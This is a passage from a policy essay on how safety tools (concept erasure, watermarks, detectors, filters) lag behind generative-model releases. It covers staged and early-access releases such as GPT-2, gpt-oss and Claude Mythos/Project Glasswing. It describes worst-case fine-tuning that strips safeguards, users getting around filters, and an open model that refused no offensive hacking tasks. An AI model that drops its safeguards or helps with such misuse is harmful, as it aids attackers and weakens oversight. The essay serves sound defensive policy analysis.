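The other half of the dilemma, the difficulty of foreseeing harm, fits generative models less well. Croy objects that Collingridge never explained what makes a technology new. The electric car of 1990 was new in a sense, but its effects were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908. An image model with a new architecture is more like the electric car. People had been making pornographic deepfakes for almost five years when Stable Diffusion came out, so its developers had good reason to expect that kind of misuse. But nobody can easily foresee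 which existing safeguards will fail on a new design, and researchers usually need the model itself to find out.

Croy also notes that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and that deciding how much to spend requires some forecast of how serious the mistakes will be. The record of past misuse provides at least a rough forecast for generative models.

### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, studies the delay between a technology and the laws that govern it, known as the pacing problem. In his chapter of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with Allenby and Herkert, he gives two causes. One is that many laws are written as if technology and scientific knowledge will not change. For example, the US Congress tied a set of clean-air requirements to one ozone standard, even though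 the same law required the regulator to keep revising that standard. The other is that legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower.

Marchant's *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) predicted that governments would not regulate AI comprehensively for some time. It recommended "soft law" as a second-best answer, meaning standards and codes of conduct that governments do not directly enforce. The gap he expected did occur, but it was not permanent, since the European Union passed its AI Act five years later. Soft law has also had trouble filling the gap. Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021) reports on a review of 634 soft-law programmes for AI, about two-thirds of which had no public mechanism for ensuring that they would deliver what they promised.

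Technology Liberation Front treats Collingridge's dilemma as more or less a restatement of the pacing problem, but the two have different remedies. A faster legislature would help with the pacing problem, although it would still not know about harms that no one had discovered.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law must not try to keep up with technology, however fast it moves. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) makes a narrower point that also applies to model releases: postponing rigid rules solves nothing unless lawmakers build in ways to learn from experience and change course.

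The pacing problem matters most for safety tools that already exist. A government could have required xAI to filter Grok's edited photographs, because image services had been using such filters for years. Requiring developers to erase a concept from a model beyond recovery would not be useful, because no published method has achieved this.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* starts from the falling cost of matching an earlier model's performance. For example, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), training GPT-3 in 2020 cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

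Toner distinguishes between restricting the most advanced models and restricting every model that reaches a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. The most advanced models need huge computing clusters, which governments can track. But models with a given ability can soon run on ordinary hardware, so keeping that ability from everyone would require increasingly intrusive surveillance and would probably still fail.

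Her alternative is to make good use of the time before a dangerous ability spreads, which she calls the adaptation buffer:

$$\text{buffer} = \text{date of wide availability} - \text{date of a clear forecast}$$

During the buffer, power companies could secure their computer systems and governments could stockpile protective equipment. Developers can lengthen the buffer by postponing open releases, and researchers can do so by recognising dangerous abilities sooner. Toner admits this may not be enough. Someone might also find a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave almost no time to prepare.

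Bernardi and colleagues place the same idea in a broader framework. They distinguish measures that change AI models, or people's access to them, from adaptation, which reduces the harm once an ability has spread. Adaptation can prevent a harmful use, block its first effects or limit the damage afterwards. For example, criminal penalties might deter some people from making intimate deepfakes, a platform's detector could stop some of the deepfakes that are made from spreading, and a quick removal service would limit the damage from the rest. Bernardi and colleagues want societies to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure the results.

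*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion essay, uses road safety as a precedent. It notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to changes such as seat belts, speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving. The precedent is encouraging, but cars had been around for more than half a century before deaths began to fall.

Safety tools for generative models fall on both sides of this division. Concept erasure changes the model, so it can protect a release only if it is ready before the developer releases the weights. A detector is a form of adaptation, and a platform can still benefit from one that becomes available after the release.

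### How long the buffer lasts

The gap between the best closed models and the best open ones is a rough measure of the buffer. Epoch AI first estimated the average gap at three months, using its index of overall ability. Its later estimate, for the period since January 2026, was four months.

The gap in cybersecurity may be slightly wider. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In one of its examples, reported by The Decoder, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on a set of 70 short hacking tasks.

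The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests may be the better guide.

These buffers are short compared with the time it takes to build safety tools. Erasure methods took at least five months, even when measured from the model their developers worked on, and the first tamper-resistant training for open language models took 17 months. Of the first methods in the record, four months would have been enough only for the early detector for diffusion images. An early forecast could add some time, but this kind of buffer is not really designed for new architectures.

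When a closed model is found to have a new hacking ability, a power company can start fixing its systems at once, and the repairs will be just as useful against an open model with a completely different design. A team working on concept erasure, however, needs to know how the new model generates images, and it can learn little about that from a demonstration of the model's abilities.

LLaDA, a language model that generates text by diffusion, had public weights from the start, so there was no period of restricted access. It also had no new ability that might have warned people of new risks, since many models already wrote text, but its design allowed a new kind of attack.

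OpenAI announced DALL-E 41 months before the release of LlamaGen, an open model of the same general type, but no erasure method appeared in that time. This was partly because interest in this type of model had faded and partly because outsiders had no weights to edit.

Open models can also catch up with frontier models in ability but not in safety. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI.

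### A race between attackers and defenders

In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues tried to calculate how long a developer should delay a release. They consider software security, where the same model can help a defender repair a flaw or an attacker exploit it.

One theory describes the release as a game between a lab, attackers and defenders. The lab moves first and commits to one of three policies. It can release the model to everyone at once, give defenders access for $W$ weeks before the public, or withhold it from both attackers and defenders. The two sides then compete over one or more software flaws for up to 48 weeks.

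The state of the game consists of the week, each side's progress on each flaw, and when any patch shipped. The attacker has to find the flaw and then build a working exploit. The defender has to find it, then write, test and ship a patch. The ship date matters because users take time to install the patch and the attacker can study it to work out what it repairs.

Each side can attempt one step a week. The chance of success depends on the model it uses and on which of five steps it attempts: finding a flaw, building an exploit, working backwards from a patch, writing a patch or testing it. A step that succeeds with probability $\kappa$ each week takes $1/\kappa$ weeks on average.

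An attack causes less damage as more users install the patch. With $d$ for the weekly damage when nobody has installed it, $\rho$ for the share of users who install it each week and $s$ for the weeks since it shipped, the damage is

$$d\,\big(1 - \min(1, \rho s)\big).$$

Landolt and colleagues set $\rho$ at about 0.11, based on an industry figure of 63 days to fix a flaw, so full protection takes nine weeks. The lab's payoff is the defender's welfare, which is negative because it consists of losses, minus a cost for each week of delay:

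$$U = u_{\text{defender}} - c\,\ell.$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of weeks the lab keeps the model from attackers and $c$ is the weekly cost of doing so. A program solves the game by working backwards from the last week, finding each side's best move in every possible state. It repeats this for every release policy and picks the one with the highest payoff.

A simpler calculation shows why early access helps. Landolt and colleagues estimated the rates for two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 and its more capable successor, Claude Mythos Preview. Each week, an attacker using Mythos has a 31% chance of finding a flaw and, once one is found, a 26% chance of building an exploit, so the two steps take about $1/0.31 + 1/0.26 \approx 7.1$ weeks on average. The next table repeats this calculation for each policy, ignoring the route through a published patch and allowing one week for shipping.

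| Who has Mythos | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

On average, the defender finishes first only when it alone has the better model. If both sides have the same model, both work faster, but the defender still has more steps to complete.

The full game produced a similar result. When both sides moved together from GPT-4o, a much older model, to Mythos, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare barely changed. When the game included two flaws, the lab's best choice for Mythos was to give defenders 24 weeks of early access. Compared with immediate release, this reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and improved the defender's welfare by 3.48 units, where one unit is the damage from a week of attacks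 on an unpatched flaw. Subtracting an assumed loss of 0.05 units for each week of delay, or 1.2 in total, leaves a net gain of about 2.3.

### Testing the assumptions

Early access for the full 48 weeks keeps the model from attackers for as long as withholding it does and costs the same, but it also lets defenders use the model. Withholding therefore had almost no chance of doing better than early access, so the comparison between early access and immediate release is more informative.

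That comparison depends on rates that nobody has measured. Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to play five security experts, gave them benchmark results and averaged their estimates of the rates. They then varied the rates at random, 150 times for each of four pairs of successive models, to reflect the disagreement among the five. Early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of these trials. But five characters played by one model may all make the same mistake, which the trials cannot detect.

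The panel's estimate that an attacker with Mythos has a 29% chance each week of turning a patch into an exploit already looks doubtful. It implies an average of more than three weeks, but Landolt and colleagues themselves cite evidence that this now takes hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an October 2026 report in which the open model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the update. Landolt and colleagues found that the weekly rate had little effect on their results, but every step in their game takes at least a week, so they could not have tested an attack that takes hours. If attackers are that fast, a defender gains less by shipping first, because most users will not have installed the patch in time.

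The recommended length of the delay is also sensitive to the game's assumptions. For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, it is 24 weeks with two flaws but only 12 with one, and real defenders face far more than two. Nobody outside the lab knows the true cost of delay, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values. Early access remained the best choice for Mythos throughout, although its ideal length changed. They say the game identifies a strategy but not a precise duration.

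The game also has only one lab, and attackers keep using the older model until that lab decides otherwise. In reality, open models keep improving in the meantime. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that this progress has made restricting models like Mythos pointless. That goes too far, because on AISI's lowest estimate open models would take about four months to catch up, which would still give defenders about 17 of their 24 weeks.

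Many of the safeguards that image and language models need do not work like software patches. A patch removes a flaw from the computers of users who install it. A new concept erasure method does not change copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and someone who wants to misuse a copy has no reason to install it. Detectors and filters are closer to patches, because a platform can add them after a release to protect its users. A team developing concept erasure also usually needs access to the weights in order to edit them, whereas a software company can look for flaws by sending requests to a model on the lab's server.

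Landolt and colleagues' most useful point for other safeguards is that the two sides can get a model on different days. Their 168-day figure should not be applied to anything else.

### When a delay shortens exposure

Suppose a safety tool takes $L$ months to build when researchers have full access to a model, and the developer delays the public release by $d$ months. Let $r$ be the speed at which researchers can work during the delay, from 0 if they have no useful access to 1 if they have everything they need. The public is then exposed to the model without the tool for

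$$\max(0,\; L - r\,d) \text{ months}.$$

The next table uses seven months for $L$, about the time it took to produce the first erasure method for Stable Diffusion.

| Delay before release | Exposure with no access | Exposure at half speed | Exposure with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 7 months | 5.5 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 7 months | 4 months | 1 month |
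| 9 months | 7 months | 2.5 months | None |

If researchers cannot access a model before its release, delaying the release by nine months also delays the safety tool by nine months, so the lag between them stays the same. Stability AI gave researchers access to Stable Diffusion 12 days before the public, which could have shortened the 203-day lag by at most 12 days.

A delay without access still postpones the harm and gives people time for preparations that do not depend on the model's design, such as passing laws or setting up services for victims. Researchers may also be able to practise on a similar open model. But none of this helps much in building a tool that has to fit a new architecture.

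One developer's delay prevents exposure only until another developer publishes a similar model. If that happened after three months in the example with full access, four months of exposure would remain even if the first developer waited a year.

The formula also overstates how much a delay helps with safeguards inside the weights. A detector that arrives one month after a release leaves platforms without it for only that month, but an erasure method that arrives one month late is too late for that release, so a delay works for erasure only if it covers the whole of $L$. Here $L$ is only the time to a first method, and a developer who wanted to wait for an independently tested one could not predict how long that would take.

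### Access for how many people?

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes Collingridge's dilemma as a conflict between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control. The conflict is unusually sharp for open weights, because publishing them lets outside researchers study and edit the model but also ends the developer's control over it. Bernardi and colleagues list outside scrutiny among the benefits of open release, and deepfakes and child abuse images among the harms it has already caused.

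The release histories fit this account, since the first safety methods came much sooner for models with public weights than for the original DALL-E. Keeping a model closed reduces its misuse but can leave researchers unprepared for the first open model that works the same way.

Private access for researchers could separate the two effects, depending on how many teams get it. Suppose again that each team needs four months plus a random delay averaging 12 months, and that 12 teams will work on the problem. The developer gives some of them access six months before the release, and the others start on release day.

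| Teams with early access | Average exposure after release |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 months |
| 1 | 3.5 months |
| 4 | 1.3 months |
| All 12 | 0.1 months |

Giving one team six months of access shortens the exposure by only a month and a half, because that team may well be slow. With four teams, at least one is likely to be quick. The figures assume that the teams work independently, so teams that all try the same idea would do worse.

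Each additional team with a copy of the weights makes a leak more likely, and a leak ends the release delay for everyone. LLaMA's weights leaked within about a week of being shared with researchers.

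## Release policies that allow for the lag

In 2019 OpenAI tried publishing a weaker version of a model first, one of the simplest ways to allow for late safeguards. Developers have since tried controlled access, hostile testing before release and early access for defenders. Each policy has only one or two well-documented cases, none with a proper comparison.

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. It published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

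Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and gave larger versions to outside research groups. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's news stories on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The full model was twice the size of the 774-million version but scored only 0.19 points higher, which OpenAI gave as one reason for releasing it. A group at the Middlebury Institute found that fine-tuned versions could produce extremist propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but said it was not accurate enough to rely on alone.

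OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by November, but that does not show that staging prevented any. GPT-2 often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, so releasing the full model in February might also have done little harm. OpenAI also could not see what people did with downloaded copies, and two Brown University graduate students had published their own replica of the full model in August.

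All four versions of GPT-2 used the same architecture, so researchers could build a detector on a small one and then test it on a larger one. A developer with a new kind of image model could likewise publish a small version first, so that outside teams could start work on erasure and watermarks before the most capable version came out. This works only if the small version is too weak to do much harm.

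### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI gave a small group access to DALL-E 2 in April 2022, began inviting a million people from its waiting list in July, and dropped the list on 28 September. Because it kept the weights private, it could check each step before taking the next. In May, after users had made three million images, it reported that automatic checks had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images people downloaded or shared. Human reviewers confirmed that about 30% of the flagged images were violations.

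Stability AI moved Stable Diffusion from a research release to public weights in 12 days. The company ran a beta test, but Kamachee and colleagues found no report that its testers had looked for intimate imagery of real people. They describe what followed using two counts from monitoring companies, though neither count is limited to Stable Diffusion. ActiveFence found that online threads about making synthetic intimate images of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors in September 2023 to the websites of 34 providers of synthetic intimate images.

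The contrast with DALL-E 2 cannot show how much the gradual opening contributed, because the two systems also differed in price, training data, filters and whether people could adapt the model. When OpenAI dropped its waiting list, Stable Diffusion had already been free to download for five weeks, so anyone who wanted sexual images had little reason to try to get around DALL-E 2's filters. Some of DALL-E 2's good record may therefore be due to Stable Diffusion's availability.

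### Attacking gpt-oss before release

OpenAI used another approach in August 2025 for gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It assumed that users would remove the safeguards and tested what the models could do without them. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

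Even then, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold in both subjects. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI writes that these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

This kind of test allows for the lag because it does not depend on a tamper-resistant safeguard that nobody has yet built. But gpt-oss passed because its capabilities were too limited, not because a safeguard held. A stronger model might fail, and its developer would then have no proven way to make the weights safe.

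Another weakness of comparing a new model with existing open ones is that each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of models could add a lot of risk even if each adds only a little. OpenAI also ran the tests itself, in two subjects and with 2025 methods, and someone may later find a better way to fine-tune the same weights.

This test would be much harder for image models to pass. A language model can write good essays without being able to explain how to make a weapon, but any image model that draws realistic people is close to being able to draw them naked. Evidence from Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggests that filtering the training data can widen that gap, though further training can close it again.

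### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders before the public. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

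Open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, was slower to benefit. Anthropic scanned this code itself and reported flaws to its maintainers. The November figures below come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. A mailing-list message by Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserves the May counts of reports and patches, and the Glasswing update gives the May count of candidates.

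| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. In May, Anthropic had said that there were few patches partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before details become public. That explanation no longer held by November, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

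Some of the reports may not have needed a fix, since about 63% of those sent by November had gone to maintainers without an independent check. Anthropic may also miss some fixes, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. However, the dashboard could overstate how many users are protected, because it does not count how many have installed the patches.

The public got a model of this class on 9 June, nine weeks after the launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the product, Fable 5, passed risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Eighteen days earlier, Anthropic had written that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Anthropic had always made wider access depend on such safeguards, not on how many flaws had been patched. Nine weeks was much less than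 the 24 weeks recommended in the game model of software security, though Fable 5's filters were meant to keep attackers from using its full abilities.

The filters soon caused a dispute. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, and the company disabled the models for everyone to comply. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*, the issue seems to have been whether users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of a broad method for doing so. Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of June. The episode shows how quickly a company can withdraw a hosted model.

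Outsiders disagree about what Glasswing achieved. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its claims. The security company VulnCheck was harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, of which attackers had exploited two. It also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed only six, all of low severity.

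VulnCheck's other main figure, 217 fixes, comes from the status column of Anthropic's public ledger, but the dashboard gives 629 patches on the same date. The low number of exploited flaws could mean that the flaws were never very dangerous, or that defenders fixed the dangerous ones in time. No one ran a comparison in which attackers and defenders got Mythos on the same day.

Early access moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to reviewing them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* reported that the company had found over 29,000 candidate flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company had already begun to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Researchers who get early access to an image model could hit a similar limit if they have no time or computing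 power to build a safeguard.

A head start also shrinks as other people get similar models. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the usual 90-day disclosure timeline to 30 days for serious flaws reported from January 2027, because others increasingly find the same flaws independently. VulnCheck's figures are consistent with this, with duplicates in the ledger rising from 2 to 1,670 between September and November.

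Applying the results to other dangers would be risky. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that Mythos was in some ways an easy case, because software companies could repair their own code within weeks. Developing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment take much longer.

### What companies promise when safeguards fall behind

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, contained the clearest promise about a safety lag. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

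Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. In the revised policy, Anthropic similarly argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

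Two months later Anthropic withheld Mythos anyway. The old promise would have required a delay under certain conditions, but the company chose this one. The new reports may help outsiders judge such choices, but they do not require Anthropic to wait.

Other companies' policies also take competitors into account. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model rated "High", but lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. In its framework of February 2025, Meta said it would not release a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta later published its most advanced open models without a public assessment against that framework. They add that, without a common standard, one company can freely publish a model that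 another would consider too dangerous.

These frameworks focus on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. They set no threshold for intimate images of real people, so a developer could meet every requirement and still release an image generator to the public without a working safeguard against its most common serious misuse.

### Whether the law covers a new architecture

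Labelling laws generally describe a system's output and not its design, so they apply to a new kind of model without amendment.

| Rule | Start date | Does it cover a new architecture? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, marking of AI output | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | Yes, for text, images, audio and video | Developers who publish only weights |
| EU ban on "nudification" systems | 2 December 2026 | Yes | Copies people already have |
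| California AI Transparency Act | Postponed from January to August 2026 | Yes, for images, audio and video | Text, and services with up to a million monthly users |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Yes, including text and virtual scenes | Content made privately with downloaded models |

The EU rule requires marks to be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible", so the standard can rise as research improves. It also requires less of a provider while no good watermark exists for its model. In practice the lag matters little here, because metadata and watermarks added to finished pictures already work with any architecture.

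The EU added the ban on nudification systems through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July. The ban covers systems meant to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, and systems whose providers take no reasonable measures to prevent such images. Regulators and courts will have to decide what is reasonable for a new model when the only available erasure method damages the pictures it makes. The ban had been in force for three days by 5 December 2026, so there is no record yet of how they will decide.

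California requires large providers to put a hidden disclosure in the pictures, video and audio their systems make, and to offer a free tool for detecting it. If a licensee removes a system's ability to add the disclosure, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out. Because revoking a licence does not delete a downloaded model, a later amendment also covers sites that host generative systems. From January 2027, these sites must not knowingly offer systems that fail to add the disclosures.

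China requires visible labels on content that could mislead people, as well as labels in the file's metadata. Social platforms must check the metadata and warn users about content that seems to be AI-generated. This gives some protection when the person who made a picture left the label out, but a platform needs a working detector to catch pictures with no metadata.

Laws about safety testing are less likely to cover a new kind of image model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, and California's SB 53 applies its transparency duties to models above $10^{26}$. Training the image models in this history took far fewer operations. A developer could therefore be legally required to mark a new model's pictures but not to test what happens after someone fine-tunes it.

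### A readiness check for Janus-Pro

Janus-Pro shows what a developer could have checked before releasing a new kind of model. DeepSeek published the weights on 27 January 2025 in two sizes, about one billion and seven billion parameters. The accompanying paper describes the model's design and benchmark scores but reports no safety tests. The next table applies five checks to the release, using research published by that date and afterwards.

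| Check | Available at release | Missing at release | When something suitable appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Existing prompt filters and nudity classifiers | A filter that downloaders could not remove | Not yet |
| Erasure | Methods for diffusion models | Any method for this type of model | EAR after 5 months, *Obliviate* after 17 |
| Evaluation under fine-tuning | The general technique | A published result for Janus-Pro | DeepSeek could have run its own test |
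| Watermark | Metadata and marks on finished pictures | A mark that came from the generation process | First token watermark after 4 months, for LlamaGen |
| Detector | General detectors | Tests on images from this model | First dedicated detector after 9 months |

Janus-Pro would have failed a strict version of the check, which required an independently tested safeguard in every row, and it would still fail today. A strict rule would therefore have permanently banned the open release, even if the rule's supporters did not intend that.

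A more practical rule would separate work that DeepSeek could do by itself from research that nobody had done. In about a month, the company could probably have fine-tuned the model to see what it would produce, added a removable filter and a pixel watermark to the standard software, and given detector developers a set of sample images. The one-month figure is an assumption. None of these steps would have stopped a determined user, but they would have protected people who ran the standard version, and everyone else would have known what to expect.

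To weigh a longer wait, suppose that the model brings benefits worth $B$ a month and causes harm worth $H$, and that newer models replace it after $T$ months whether or not its developer waits. A wait of $d$ months produces a safeguard that prevents a share $a$ of the harm. Releasing at once is worth $(B-H)T$, while waiting is worth $(B-(1-a)H)(T-d)$. Waiting is better if

$$\frac{H}{B} > \frac{d}{aT + (1-a)d}.$$

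The next table is for a model that stays useful for 24 months. The last column shows how large the harm must be, compared with the benefit, for the wait to be worthwhile.

| Wait | Harm the safeguard prevents | Harm needed to justify the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month, for the practical steps | 10% | 30% of the benefit |
| 5 months, for EAR | 10% | 72% |
| 5 months, for EAR | 50% | 34% |
| 17 months, for *Obliviate* | 50% | 83% |
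| 17 months, for *Obliviate* | 90% | 73% |

The choice between one month and five depends mainly on how many people who want to misuse the model would remove the safeguard. In a test on fixed prompts, EAR cut the number that produced nudity by 57%, but the real reduction in harm would be smaller if people could undo the edit or download an unedited copy from someone else. The formula also leaves out EAR's damage to picture quality, and counting it would make the wait harder to justify.

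Janus-Pro's harm was probably small compared with its benefit. It made pictures of only 384 by 384 pixels, and anyone who wanted a realistic fake could already download more capable diffusion models, such as FLUX, for free. This supports a wait of about a month at most, and perhaps none beyond the time needed for the tests. The case for waiting would have been much stronger for the first open model that could make convincing images of real people.

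If DeepSeek had waited five months to release Janus-Pro, EAR might not have been built in that time, since Fan and colleagues used the public weights to build it. DeepSeek would have had to share the weights privately with several research groups, or publish the smaller version first, so that researchers had a model to work on. Publishing the smaller version first fits the lesson from GPT-2, although that version could also make pictures and was not harmless.

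### Objections to waiting

A delay keeps useful models from people who would use them well. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) support early access for defenders but acknowledge that it slows the spread of benefits, makes developers' claims harder to verify and divides organisations into those with access and those without. Hospitals and water companies, for example, may need protection more than Glasswing's large partners, yet have fewer staff who could use the model. Ee and Kraprayoon propose that governments help choose which defenders to support first and help turn models into tools those defenders can use. Without that help, they argue, the extra time may be wasted.

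*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from summer 2026, describes a different drawback of delaying release. A company that keeps its best model to itself can still use it to build a more powerful successor, while the public falls further behind and has less chance to notice a danger. The essay recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use, though it concedes that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. The argument is strongest for models that can do AI research, and weak for an image generator that can't help its developer design the next one.

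These costs are a reason to keep any wait short and tie it to particular tests. In Qi's game model, a fixed waiting period leads companies to freeze their AI models earlier and release worse ones. In the game, nothing about the AI model improves during the wait, so the result does not cover a period in which outsiders are building safeguards.

Open-source developers object that researchers cannot build safeguards for a new kind of model without access to it, and the release histories support them. Giving several teams private access can only partly replace public release, because a developer may pick friendly researchers or refuse to let them publish. An agreement that lets researchers publish whatever they find would address that concern better than a promise of cooperation.

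Small developers have a more practical complaint, which is that they may lack the staff for testing. DeepSeek could spend a month on it, but a university group might not be able to. Some safeguards, such as Stable Signature and EAR, are easy to apply once they exist, but testing them against people who try to remove them takes more work. Public institutes or hosting sites could run a shared set of tests so that each developer did not have to build its own. California's rule exempts small services based on their number of users, but this works poorly for open weights, because a small group's model can spread to millions of people after release.

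Shared tests would also give governments an alternative to banning a model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that officials who can't evaluate open models may block the release of such models if one alarms them. They want the US government's AI testing centre to develop evaluations that assume users will remove the safeguards, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did.

The hardest objection to answer is that someone else will release a similar model anyway. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its pledge, and past releases partly support it. Students copied GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it, Stable Diffusion followed DALL-E 2 within months, and people who disliked the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0 went back to version 1.x.

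But a delay can still be useful even if a rival releases its own model later, provided defenders have access to the delayed model and use the time before the rival's release. The objection about rivals is strongest when an equally capable open model is already available, as it was for Janus-Pro, and weakest for the first model of its kind. It also hardly applies to steps that require no delay. Whatever its rivals do, a developer can filter the training data while preparing it, test the model under fine-tuning before announcing it, and include a watermark in the decoder.
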